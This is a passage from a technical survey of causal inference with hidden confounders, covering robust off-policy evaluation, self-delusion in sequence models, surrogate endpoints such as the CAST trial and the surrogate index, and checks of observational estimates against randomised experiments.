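An example adapted from Namkoong and colleagues shows how badly this can go. Each week for 20 weeks, a tutor decides whether to give a student an extra lesson. The lessons have no effect. Half of the students will pass and half will fail regardless, and the tutor has a faint sense of which are which. Those who will pass get a lesson 54.5% of the time (odds of 1.2 to 1), and the others 45.5% of the time (1 to 1.2). Among the students who get all 20 lessons, those who pass outnumber those who fail by 38 to 1. Off-policy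 evaluation would therefore predict a pass rate of 97% if every student always got the lesson and 3% if nobody ever did. The true rate is 50% in both cases. Even an unlimited log would give the same wrong answer, and the distortion grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden causes can affect every decision, almost any off-policy estimate is open to question. They get useful bounds by assuming that a hidden cause affects only one decision and that the analyst knows which. In sepsis, they argue, unrecorded illnesses mainly affect the first decision about antibiotics, after which a trained team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Because only one decision is affected, they need worst-case weights only at that step. They turn the search for these weights into a regression problem that penalizes errors in one direction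 more than the other, and prove that the estimated bound converges to the right value as the log grows if the regression model has the right form.

In a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, they compared policies that differ only in whether they start with antibiotics. Their sensitivity parameter, Γ, compares the odds of an action between two hidden states, so world C has Γ = 16. They built in a hidden cause with Γ = 5. Their bounds still showed that starting with antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, whereas a cruder bound that rescales every outcome became uninformative at Γ = 1.75.

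Another simulation compared two treatment plans for autistic children who speak very little. One uses a speech device throughout, and the other starts with language therapy and adds the device for children who respond slowly. In the simulated log, clinicians gave scarce devices to children they expected to benefit. When the second plan was actually worse, standard evaluation ranked it better, but the bounds at Γ = 2 correctly showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage. The method has not been extended to logs in which even two to five decisions have hidden causes, because the worst case then becomes much harder to compute.

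### Processes that go on indefinitely

For a process with no fixed end, multiplying weights is hopeless. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, compare instead how often each recorded state occurs in the long run under the new policy and under the old one. Call this ratio w(s). If s′ is the state that follows s, the ratio has to satisfy

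w(k) = E[ w(s) · π(a|s) / π₀(a|s, u) | s′ = k ]

for every state k, where π is the new policy and π₀ the one that produced the log. The equation says that arrivals in each state must add up. Nobody can observe π₀(a|s, u), because it depends on the hidden cause, but Λ limits it. Each permitted version gives a different w, and the lowest and highest long-run rewards among them are the bounds. Kallus and Zhou prove that these are sharp and that estimates of them converge as the log grows.

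The method assumes that past actions do not influence the hidden cause. The cause may be fixed for each person, like social background, or arise afresh at each step, but it cannot be an unrecorded condition that an earlier treatment changed. The tests were also small. In a random walk between two states, with a hidden cause that changed the odds of each action threefold, the true average reward of 1.5 lay within the bounds at Λ = 3 in every version tested. In a three-by-three grid with an unrecorded wind, the bounds stabilized as the log grew from 250 to 10,000 steps. Calculating the bounds exactly is impractical for large problems, so the method uses an approximate search, which would make the bounds too narrow if it missed the worst case.

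### Fitted-Q-iteration with a worst case at every step

Bruns-Smith and Zhou adapt fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each step, it fits a model that predicts the immediate reward plus the value of acting as well as possible afterwards, for every recorded state and action. The robust version replaces the average in that prediction with the worst-case weighted average, so it allows for a hidden cause at every decision. This requires estimating the extremes of a distribution, which is error-prone. In one simulation at Λ = 15, correcting for errors in those estimates cut the mean squared error from 433 to 2.7.

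This method requires hidden causes to affect later steps only through the recorded state. That rules out a lasting hidden cause such as a patient's social background, which Kallus and Zhou's assumption permits. The analyst can partly check this requirement. Under some further conditions, it is met if earlier recorded states don't help predict the next state once the current one is known. If earlier states do help, the analyst can add them to the description of the current state, but the log then contains fewer comparable cases. The compounding is also milder with this method. In a simple linear model of a stable process, the gap between the ordinary and the worst-case value grows at most in proportion to the number of steps and to the logarithm of Λ.

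In a simulated clinic, patients have a hidden condition that makes an aggressive treatment either very good or very bad. On average the aggressive treatment is 0.5 worse per step than a moderate one, but doctors can see the condition and give it more often when it helps, so in the log it looks about 1.3 better. Over five steps, always choosing the moderate treatment is worth 0 and always choosing the aggressive one is worth −2.5. Ordinary fitted-Q-iteration learned a policy worth −2.34. The robust version reached −2.01 at Λ = 2, close to the true limit of 2.04, and −1.82 at Λ = 4. Adding the previous state brought it to −1.57. The robust version did better than the ordinary one at every setting, even though the hidden condition persisted over time, which violates the method's assumption. But at best it recovered only about a third of the loss, while always choosing the moderate treatment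 would have avoided all of it.

In another of their simulations, learners ran live experiments after learning from a log. A learner that took the log at face value lost more than ten times as much over 250 trials as a learner with no log, because it started confident in the wrong actions. A learner that used the log only to set robust upper limits lost less than half as much as the one with no log.

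Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied the method to hospital records of sepsis patients, with 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) as the possible treatments. As they increased Λ, the recommended policy moved away from fluids alone and towards vasopressors. They note that this shift agrees with some clinical studies. The records contain no test of whether patients would have done better under the recommended policy.

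### Whether anyone can know Λ

All of these bounds depend on Λ, which the log does not determine. World A has Λ = 1 and worlds B and C have Λ = 4, yet all three produce the same table. A critic can say that the method only replaces the missing knowledge with an assumption about a single number. An analyst who picks Λ = 2 will report that the exercises help, while one who picks Λ = 4 will report that the log can't show whether they do.

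Analysts usually benchmark Λ against recorded causes. They remove one recorded variable, re-estimate the propensities, and measure how far the odds of the action shift. If smoking is the strongest recorded influence on a treatment and shifts the odds by a factor of three, a doctor who doubts that any unrecorded influence is stronger has a reason to choose Λ = 3. In the sepsis records, removing variables one at a time gave a Λ of 1.42 at the 90th percentile of the shifts and 2.48 at the 99th.

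Benchmarking helps by giving Λ a scale that a doctor or a teacher can discuss, but it doesn't answer the critic, because the step from recorded to unrecorded causes is still a judgement. Removing one variable may shift the odds very little if others carry much of the same information. A doctor's overall impression of a patient may also matter more than any single measurement. Suppose the tutoring service finds in an earlier year's records that 70% of students with good attendance completed the exercises, against 30% of the rest, which is a shift of 2.33. If the service assumes that motivation matters no more than attendance, it will conclude that the exercises add at least 4.8 points, which would be wrong in world C.

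It is safer to report the value of Λ at which the conclusion fails and let others judge whether a hidden cause could be that strong. A large value can settle the question. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued in 1959 that for a hidden trait to explain smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody could name such a trait. For the exercises, the conclusion fails at 2.64, and the influence of a trait as ordinary as motivation might well exceed that.

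### Recovering a single answer from repeated observations

A log of many steps may also contain enough indirect evidence about the hidden cause to narrow the range to a single value. In the earlier example, maths club membership and a study timetable were two indirect signs of motivation. In a process over time, successive observations can serve the same purpose, since each is a noisy measurement of the same hidden state.

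Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, work this out for partially observed processes, in which a hidden state S affects both the logged action A and the reward R, and the record contains only an observation O. The new policy π may use only O. For a single decision, they need a bridge function b that satisfies

E[ b(A, O) | S, A ] = E[ R · π(A|O) | S, A ]

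If they knew b, they could sum b(a, O) over the possible actions and average the result over the log to get the new policy's value. They can't solve this equation directly because S is hidden. But they prove that, when suitable bridge functions exist, they can replace S with the previous observation and solve the resulting equation. For longer processes, the equation also includes the value of later steps.

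One experiment used 10,000 records of 100 steps each to evaluate a policy that acts at random in a toy process with two hidden states, two observations and two actions. When the logged action matched the hidden state 75% of the time, the policy's true value was 4.94. Treating the observation as the state gave an estimate of 7.0, and the corrected method gave 5.01. When the action matched only 25% of the time, the true value was 5.03. Treating the observation as the state then gave 3.01, and the corrected method gave 5.07.

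As with the club and the timetable, the observations must be rich enough to reflect every hidden state, and an analyst can't check this because the hidden states can't be counted. The previous observation must also be related to the current action and reward only through the hidden state. Small errors in the table can become large errors in the bridge function. If a service's analyst doubts any of this, the bounds are safer because they don't depend on it.

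*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) extends the idea to methods that first learn a model of the environment and then plan with it. The method corrects the predicted rewards using observed traces of the hidden context, assuming that the relevant tables are invertible. It does not correct the predicted state changes in the same way, so they still average over the hidden contexts in which the expert chose each action. If doctors gave a drug mostly to patients who were about to improve anyway, the model would still predict improvement after the drug.

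### Self-delusion in sequence models

A sequence model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns to predict the next item in a record from the items before it. It can act as an agent by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing that. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can fail when the experts acted on information missing from the record, even if the model predicts the experts perfectly.

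The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The log records only which box the expert opened and what was inside, which was always the prize. A model trained on this log correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box and will find the prize. If the model picks a box at random, it will still predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. This happens because the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was.

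In general, let θ be the hidden context, a an action and o what follows. A model that treats the action as an observation updates its estimate of the context by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the middle factor does not belong there, and the right update is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The difference can be large enough that a loss raises the estimated chance that a machine is the best. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose each machine starts with a 20% chance of being the best, and the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The first formula raises machine 3's chance to 33%, because an expert would probably have picked the best machine, while the second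 lowers it to 8%. With the first formula, the model settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. With the second, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs.

The same error affects systems that use a model to choose the actions that usually accompany a desired result. In the tutoring log, 65% of the students who passed had completed the exercises, compared with 50% of all students. A model trained on that log and instructed to act like a student who passes would complete the exercises more often, which in world C would make it less likely to pass. Choosing to aim for a pass is an action, and treating it as an observed pass adds false evidence about motivation.

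A language model's own sentences are also actions. If the model guesses something about the user and then reads that guess as part of the conversation, it can treat the guess as evidence that the guess is correct. Adding large amounts of a model's output to its training data would reinforce its errors in the same way. The effect is negligible when the observations make the hidden context clear, for instance when the user has already explained the situation. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a paper on a related failure called predictor-policy incoherence, in which the confounder is the model's implicit guess about who is producing a series of actions.

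The remedy is to train the model to treat its own actions as interventions. During training, the model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden context reveals what they would have done. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the series continues from the action the model chose. The model then learns about the context only from what follows its actions.

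This needs an expert who is available throughout training, and a log can't take that expert's place. Once the model chooses differently from the logged expert, the rest of that record no longer applies. Switching to another record that contains the chosen action doesn't help, because that record may come from a different hidden context. Ortega and colleagues stress that the difficulty would remain even if the log contained every possible sequence of actions and observations. Training from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about the hidden cause, and they left open how to build those assumptions into training.

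## Surrogate outcomes in medicine and policy

Drug regulators, unlike the tutoring service, usually have a randomised trial of the action they are considering. But the trial may end years before the outcome that matters, or that outcome may be too rare for the trial to measure. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fever vaccines for Europeans. Because the virus is not endemic in Europe, researchers can't usefully compare infection rates there, so they measure antibodies instead. The antibodies are a surrogate, a proxy that researchers measure after an action to judge its effect on an outcome that comes later or is harder to measure.

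A randomized vaccine trial can show the vaccine's effect on a surrogate without confounding, but not whether the outcome will also change. To infer that, researchers have often relied on observational logs in which the surrogate and the outcome are correlated.

### A failure and a success

Patients with frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress such beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether this saves lives. The patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a review of one of the drugs. Each heartbeat pumped out no more than 55% of the blood in the heart's main chamber. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and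 kept only the patients whose premature beats it suppressed. They then assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that deaths from irregular heartbeats were 3.6 times as common on the drugs as on the placebo. Deaths from all causes were 2.5 times as common (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because more patients died on it.

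The drugs suppressed the premature beats. The usual explanation for the deaths is that the drugs also provoked other, fatal rhythms. A log could have accurately linked fewer premature beats to longer lives, and the link could even have been causal, but the log would have contained no information about the drugs' other effects.

A surrogate worked much better in a trial of GAIN, a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested whether the first six quarters of employment records could have predicted the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. They set aside the later records from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment predicts the nine-year average. Their estimate for Riverside was close to the effect the trial eventually measured, and its standard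 error was 35% smaller. This was a favourable case because the six quarters are part of the nine-year average, whereas premature heartbeats have no such relation to death.

### Three criteria for a surrogate

Let A be the action, M the surrogate and G the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that M is a valid surrogate if, among people with the same M, those who got the action and those who didn't have the same distribution of G. For a yes-or-no surrogate in a randomised trial, it follows that

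effect of A on G = [P(M=1 | A=1) − P(M=1 | A=0)] × [E(G | M=1) − E(G | M=0)]

The first factor is the effect on the surrogate and the second is the gap in outcomes between people with high and low M. Checking the criterion requires measuring G in a trial of the action, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A check on one drug is also weak evidence about the next, which may have different side effects.

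Even when Prentice's criterion holds, it doesn't protect individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the criterion holds, the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate, and raising the surrogate harms nobody. The treatment still harms 23.5% of people, although it raises the rate of good outcomes by three percentage points. It harms some people and helps others through effects that bypass the surrogate, and these effects cancel out in the averages that the criterion compares.

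Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal surrogacy in 2002. It requires that the action not change the distribution of outcomes among people whose surrogate would be the same with or without the action. Prentice's criterion does not ensure this, because treated and untreated people with the same observed M may not be comparable. Some treated patients have a good reading only because of the drug, while untreated patients with the same reading have it without the drug. But principal surrogacy places no requirement on people whose surrogate does change, and we cannot identify the people whose surrogate would stay the same, because we see each person under only one condition. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites counterexamples by Pearl and Elias Bareinboim in which a surrogate satisfies principal surrogacy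 but is useless for prediction, or predicts well but does not satisfy it.

The strong surrogate criterion, which Steffen Lauritzen proposed in 2004, requires that the action affect the outcome only through the surrogate. It implies principal surrogacy and rules out side effects like those that probably killed patients in CAST. It still allows a hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome, which can make even the predicted sign of the action's effect on the outcome wrong.

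### The surrogate paradox

Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia described this failure in 2007. In the surrogate paradox, an action raises the surrogate on average, the surrogate raises the outcome on average, and the action lowers the outcome on average. Suppose there are two kinds of people and the action affects G only through M:

| | 80% of people | 20% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the action on M | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
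| Effect of one unit of M on G | +0.1 | +1 | +0.28 |
| Effect of the action on G | +0.1 | −1 | −0.12 |

More M is good for everybody. But the action raises it mostly in people who gain little from it, and lowers it in the people who need it most. Multiplying the two averages would give a forecast of 0.6 × 0.28 = +0.168. The correct calculation averages the product, which adds a covariance:

average effect on G = 0.6 × 0.28 + covariance = 0.168 − 0.288 = −0.12

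The surrogate is strong by construction. It also meets the principal criterion trivially, because the action changes M for everybody.

The difficulty remains even with experiments on each link. One trial could randomise the action and estimate the 0.6, and another could randomise M and estimate the 0.28. But as Chetty and Imai (2025) point out in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, the average product of the two effects would still be unidentified, because neither trial shows whether the people whose M responds well to the action are the people who benefit from the change in M.

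Chen, Geng and Jia illustrated the paradox with invented figures for a heart drug. For 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a regular heartbeat from 2% to 99%, but a regular heartbeat raises their chance of survival only from 98% to 99%. For the other 30%, the drug lowers the chance of a regular heartbeat from 98% to 79%, and a regular heartbeat raises their chance of survival from zero to 98%. On average, the drug raises the chance of a regular heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and a regular heartbeat raises the chance of survival by 30 points, but the drug lowers the chance of survival by 4.9 points. This is probably not what happened in CAST, since the researchers had already checked that the drugs suppressed premature beats in the patients they enrolled. A direct harmful effect explains those deaths more simply.

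### Ruling the paradox out

If a strong yes-or-no surrogate shares no hidden cause with the outcome, the surrogate paradox cannot occur, because the action's effect on the outcome equals its average effect on the surrogate multiplied by the surrogate's average effect on the outcome. Randomising the action does not rule out a hidden cause, because the surrogate still depends on each patient's prior characteristics. The trial alone cannot confirm that no such cause exists.

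If M has more than two levels, the paradox can occur even without a hidden cause. Suppose an action moves everybody from M=1 to either 0 or 3, with equal probability. M rises by 0.5 on average. But G falls on average if dropping to 0 lowers it more than rising to 3 raises it, which can happen even when higher M is always better.

With a hidden cause, it is enough that the action affects G only through M and lowers M for nobody, and that higher M harms nobody. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that, for a yes-or-no strong surrogate, the share of people the action harms is at most the share whose surrogate it lowers plus the share whom a higher surrogate harms. Both of these last two shares depend on comparing two possible results for the same person, so a trial cannot measure them directly. It is not enough for higher M to help on average, because the action might raise M only in the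 minority whom higher M harms.

In 2011, Zhenguo Wu and colleagues gave conditions, using only averages, under which an action that shifts the distribution of M upwards cannot lower the average outcome. The average outcome must rise with M in at least one arm of a trial, and treated people must do at least as well on average as untreated people at every level of M. We can test these conditions only in a trial that recorded G. They are more useful for deciding whether later trials of the same treatment can stop early than for judging a new treatment.

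Yin and colleagues need less. They assume a strong yes-or-no surrogate, outcomes under the old treatment from an earlier study, and surrogate readings from a trial of the new one. They also need γ, the average effect of setting M to 1 instead of 0. Writing A=0 for the old treatment and A=1 for the new, their main bound takes three steps:

P(G=1 | do(A=1)) ≥ P(G=1 | do(M=1)) − P(M=0 | A=1)

P(G=1 | do(M=1)) = γ + P(G=1 | do(M=0)) ≥ γ + P(G=1, M=0 | A=0)

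effect of A on G ≥ γ − P(M=0 | A=1) − P(G=1, M=1 | A=0)

The first line holds because the new treatment can do worse than setting M to 1 only for people whose M stays at 0. The second uses the fact that people who did well with M at 0 would also do well if we set it to 0. The third subtracts the success rate under the old treatment. For the hypothetical heart drug, the bound is 30.1 − 7.0 − 30.2 = −7.1 points, which does not exclude harm. It would exclude harm only if a regular heartbeat raised survival by more than 37.2 points on average.

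Together with a second bound of the same type, this gives the best test possible from these data. Whenever the test fails, the paradox is still possible given everything the researchers know. The conditions are less testable than Yin and colleagues suggest when they say that only observed quantities are involved. One of those quantities, γ, is the effect of setting M, which a confounded log doesn't identify, so researchers have to learn it from another source.

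### The surrogate index

Athey and colleagues combine two sources. A trial records the action and the surrogates but not the outcome, and a log records the surrogates and the outcome but not the action. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the log among people with given surrogate values:

μ(m) = E[G | M=m, log]

Here m may be a whole list of measures, and in practice the index also takes account of characteristics recorded before the action. To estimate the action's effect, one computes the index for everybody in the trial and compares its average between the two arms:

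effect = E[μ(M) | A=1, trial] − E[μ(M) | A=0, trial]

If the relationships are linear, this means multiplying the effect on each surrogate by its coefficient in a regression of the outcome on all the surrogates.

To derive the formula, begin with an identity for each arm of the trial:

E[G | A=a, trial] = Σ_m E[G | M=m, A=a, trial] · P(m | A=a, trial)

*Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion, and it lets us drop A=a from the first factor. *Comparability* means people with the same surrogate values have the same distribution of outcomes in the trial and in the log, so we can replace the first factor with μ(m). The log must also contain every surrogate value that occurs in the trial. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications in these two datasets, apart from the requirements about which values occur.

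The tutoring service can use the index to judge its reminders. Suppose it sends them to a random half of its students, and they raise completion from 40% to 60%. It hasn't seen any exam results from this trial, but its old log gives pass rates of 78% for completers and 42% for others. The index forecasts a gain of 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 points. In each of the three worlds that fit the log, suppose reminders affect passing only through completion and raise completion by 20 points for every kind of student:

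| | A: exercises help | B: exercises do nothing | C: exercises harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the index | +7.2 | +7.2 | +7.2 |
| True effect of reminders | +7.2 | 0 | −2.1 |

Reminders affect passing only through completion in all three worlds, so completion is a strong surrogate. The index still fails in B and C because motivation affects both completing and passing. In world B, as calculated earlier, 75% of completers pass with a reminder and 82.5% pass without one, so surrogacy fails. If the log came from a year without reminders, 82.5% of its completers would pass instead of 78%, and comparability would fail too.

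Adding surrogates can reduce bias when one measure misses part of the effect. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that learns from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. If it then judges a clickbait advertisement by clicks, it will overestimate sales. Also measuring time spent on the website would help separate curious visitors from interested ones. But Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, warn that fitting outcomes to many early measures can favour measures that predict the outcome without responding to the action.

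The index can even get the sign of the effect wrong. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) reports a simulation in which the surrogate worked against the outcome, and the index estimated an effect of −0.09 when the true effect was 0.41. A diagnostic test detected the problem in every run. According to the paper, passing this test does not establish surrogacy, and failing it may only mean that the prediction model has the wrong form.

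A good match in one completed trial is also limited evidence. Margueritte and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, multiplying any single measure that the action affects by a suitable constant makes its average effect equal the effect on the outcome. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that zero error in one trial does not imply accurate predictions in others, and evaluates indices across many trials instead.

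The index also assumes that the surrogate comes before the outcome. Chetty and Imai describe an experiment in which researchers paid Indian farmers not to burn crop residue and used satellite images to judge whether they had burned it. Here the surrogate comes after the outcome, so the calculation has to start from how burning affects the images. The satellite method detected 53% of the plots that farmers had left unburned, so dividing the payments' effect on the satellite measure by 0.53 gives an estimate of their true effect.

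### Repairing the index

If the service had indirect signs of motivation, it could correct the forecast for reminders. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, adapt proximal inference, which uses two traces of a hidden cause, to the case where the trial lacks the outcome and the log lacks the action. They replace μ(M) with a bridge function h(W, M) that satisfies

E[G | Z, M, log] = E[h(W, M) | Z, M, log]

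Here W could be maths club membership, which both datasets must contain, and Z a study timetable, which only the log needs. World C has the same club and timetable rates as before, so the log gives the values of h in this table. The service then counts students in each arm of its reminder trial:

| Per 1,000 students | h | With reminders | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, in the club | 1.29 | 405 | 295 |
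| Completed, not in the club | −0.41 | 195 | 105 |
| Did not complete, in the club | 1.26 | 145 | 255 |
| Did not complete, not in the club | −0.14 | 255 | 345 |
| Average of h | | 0.5895 | 0.6105 |

The difference is −2.1 points, the true effect in world C. Besides the earlier conditions on the two traces, the calculation assumes that reminders affect passing only through completion and that membership reflects motivation the same way in the trial and the log.

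Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the trial's participants into two groups, hid fourth-year earnings in one and treatment in the other, and used earnings and employment in years two and three as surrogates. The effect on weekly earnings estimated from the trial itself was $15.30. The ordinary index gave $7.05, and the proximal index gave $16.43 with a standard error of $7.92.

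The match is encouraging but imprecise, since the 95% interval around the proximal estimate runs from about $1 to $32 and includes the ordinary estimate. The traces were a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was the participant's first language. If employers value the certificate itself, it directly affects employment in years two and three, which violates the method's assumptions. The proximal method also assumes that training has no direct effect on later earnings, but such an effect could explain why the ordinary index fell short. Finally, randomly splitting a single trial guaranteed that the two samples were comparable, and a real log would not come with that guarantee.

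Another repair works when the log does record the action. Chetty and Imai describe its use on class sizes. In a Tennessee experiment, small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.19 standard deviations, while in New York City's records pupils in small classes scored 0.12 lower. The difference suggests that New York put weaker pupils in small classes. Subtracting the experimental effect from the scores of New York pupils in small classes gives an estimate of their other advantages, which can then be adjusted for when comparing graduation rates. The method assumes that the same hidden advantages affect both scores and graduation. It also needs long-term records of the action, so it can't be used to evaluate a new action.

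Some recent methods try to limit the damage from a bad surrogate without assuming that anyone can correct it. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, work out the range of possible long-term effects when surrogacy fails but comparability holds. If the trial records at least some outcomes, researchers can check how much surrogacy changes the answer. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, start with an estimate that does not assume surrogacy and compare it with more precise estimates that do. They give each alternative the score

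max[(difference from the first estimate)² − sampling variance of that difference, 0] + variance of the alternative

and choose the estimate with the lowest score, where the first estimate's score is simply its variance. An alternative therefore has to gain more in precision than it appears to lose in bias.

They applied this to an HIV trial with 2,139 participants, using the count of CD4 immune cells at week 20 as a surrogate for the count at week 96. The surrogacy assumption cut the standard error from 9.2 to 3.9 cells per cubic millimetre, but it also roughly halved the estimated benefit, to 31.5. Early readings of the outcome were enough in GAIN, but here they seem to have missed much of the effect. The method works less well when the bias is moderate. In simulations of moderate bias with 1,000 people, its confidence intervals missed the true effect too often, although this problem disappeared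 with 20,000.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address the fact that nobody sees the same person with and without treatment. They start from a trial that recorded both surrogate and outcome, and consider a range of ways in which the two sets of results could be related. Let Δ_M be a person's change in a transformed version of the surrogate and Δ_G the change in the outcome. They choose the transformation with the highest worst-case value of

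2 · E[Δ_M · Δ_G] − E[Δ_M²]

A transformation that ignores the surrogate has a score of zero. If another transformation has a positive worst-case score, then in every case considered, Δ_M and Δ_G are positively aligned, meaning that their average product is positive. If none does, the method shrinks the surrogate's weight to zero. The surrogate may still be good, but the data can't guarantee it.

The authors acknowledge that positive alignment does not rule out the surrogate paradox either. In the 80–20 example, M and G rise together in most people and fall together in the rest, so the product of their changes averages +0.28. Yet on average the action raises M by 0.6 and lowers G by 0.12.

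## What collections of randomised experiments show

Researchers usually can't confirm from a log alone the assumptions they need to estimate a causal effect. But if someone has also run a randomised trial of the same action, they can estimate the effect without using the randomisation and compare that estimate with the trial's result. They have done this for job training, advertising, website settings and medical treatments, and the accuracy of the estimates varied widely.

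### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of experimental and observational estimates in 1986. The National Supported Work programme in the United States had provided up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as mothers on welfare and men who had been in prison or addicted to drugs. It had assigned applicants at random to training or a control group, and the trial showed that training raised earnings in 1978 by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys and adjusted for recorded differences such as age, education and race. Many of the new estimates were large and negative, which would mean that training had reduced earnings. The estimates also varied widely between statistical models, and tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify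 the better ones.

Unlike the trainees, most of the men in the surveys were married, and they had earned $14,000 to $19,000 on average in 1975, against the trainees' $3,000. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with modern methods, including machine learning. They focused on 185 trained men with recorded earnings for both 1974 and 1975, for whom the trial showed a gain of $1,794. An unadjusted comparison with one survey gave a loss of $8,497. After adjustment, every method gave a gain, and several came close to the trial's figure. With the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. For LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacked earnings for 1974, most estimates were still negative.

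Imbens and Xu also ran a check that doesn't need a trial, estimating the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before it began, when the true effect must be zero. All the estimates that used survey comparisons were large and negative, even in the sample where the 1978 estimates had been close to the trial's. This doesn't prove that the 1978 estimates were biased, because Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment for this check, and those earnings may have been the main confounder. But without the trial, researchers would have had little reason to trust the estimates that turned out to be right.

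The tutoring service could run this check if it had its students' exam results from the year before. Suppose 90% of motivated students and 30% of the others passed that exam, as in world B, where the exercises do nothing. Completing this year's exercises would then appear to raise last year's pass rate by 36 points.

Estimates that are accurate on average can also be badly wrong about individuals. In the sample that gave good averages, the estimated effect of training, which varied with a man's characteristics, ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the survey data. The survey estimates implied that training harmed more than a quarter of the men. An agency choosing trainees by those estimates would have turned away many men whom the training probably helped. The two sets of estimates agreed much better once Imbens and Xu dropped the men who had no close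 counterpart in the survey.

### Advertisements and user settings

LaLonde had to borrow a comparison group from elsewhere, whereas a large website has detailed records of its own users. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether these records make the problem easier, using 663 advertising experiments at Facebook and more than 5,000 recorded features. They designed the study to improve on a 2019 comparison, which covered 15 Facebook experiments and used older methods and fewer features.

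In each experiment, Facebook withheld an advertisement from a random control group. The researchers set that group aside and compared people who saw the advertisement with people who were eligible to see it but did not. They adjusted for the recorded differences in two ways, by matching people with similar chances of seeing the advertisement, and by a machine-learning version of the doubly robust estimator. The table shows the median percentage increase that each method attributed to the advertisement:

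| Outcome | Experiment | Matching | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

The machine-learning estimates differed significantly from the experimental ones in three-quarters of cases, and some had the wrong sign. Among final steps, in the tenth of cases where the experiments showed increases of around 4%, the median machine-learning estimate was a decrease of 7%.

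Adjustment with the machine-learning method gave a more accurate estimate than the raw comparison in about four-fifths of cases, but the remaining error was usually large. Both methods did worse when an advertiser was targeting people who had already interacted with it. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an advertisement, and it does not keep most of the information that decides the result. The tutoring software that showed hints at random avoided this problem by recording the probabilities it used. An advertising platform could in principle keep similar records, but Gordon and colleagues doubt that any would find it worthwhile.

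Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, studied four Twitter features that users could switch off: personalised push notifications, personalised emails, an algorithmic timeline, and a filter that hides low-quality notifications. They had an experiment for each feature, in which a random control group never got it. They compared users who kept the feature with the 1% to 10% who switched it off, and checked the result against the experiment.

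The experiments showed that each of the three personalised features increased the time people spent on Twitter or on their timelines. The comparisons between users suggested that each one reduced it, under all four methods used. For the filter, the comparisons correctly showed that it reduced the blocking of strangers, but overstated the reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Weighting had made the groups similar on almost all of the 12 recorded characteristics, so the usual check for a successful adjustment did not reveal these errors.

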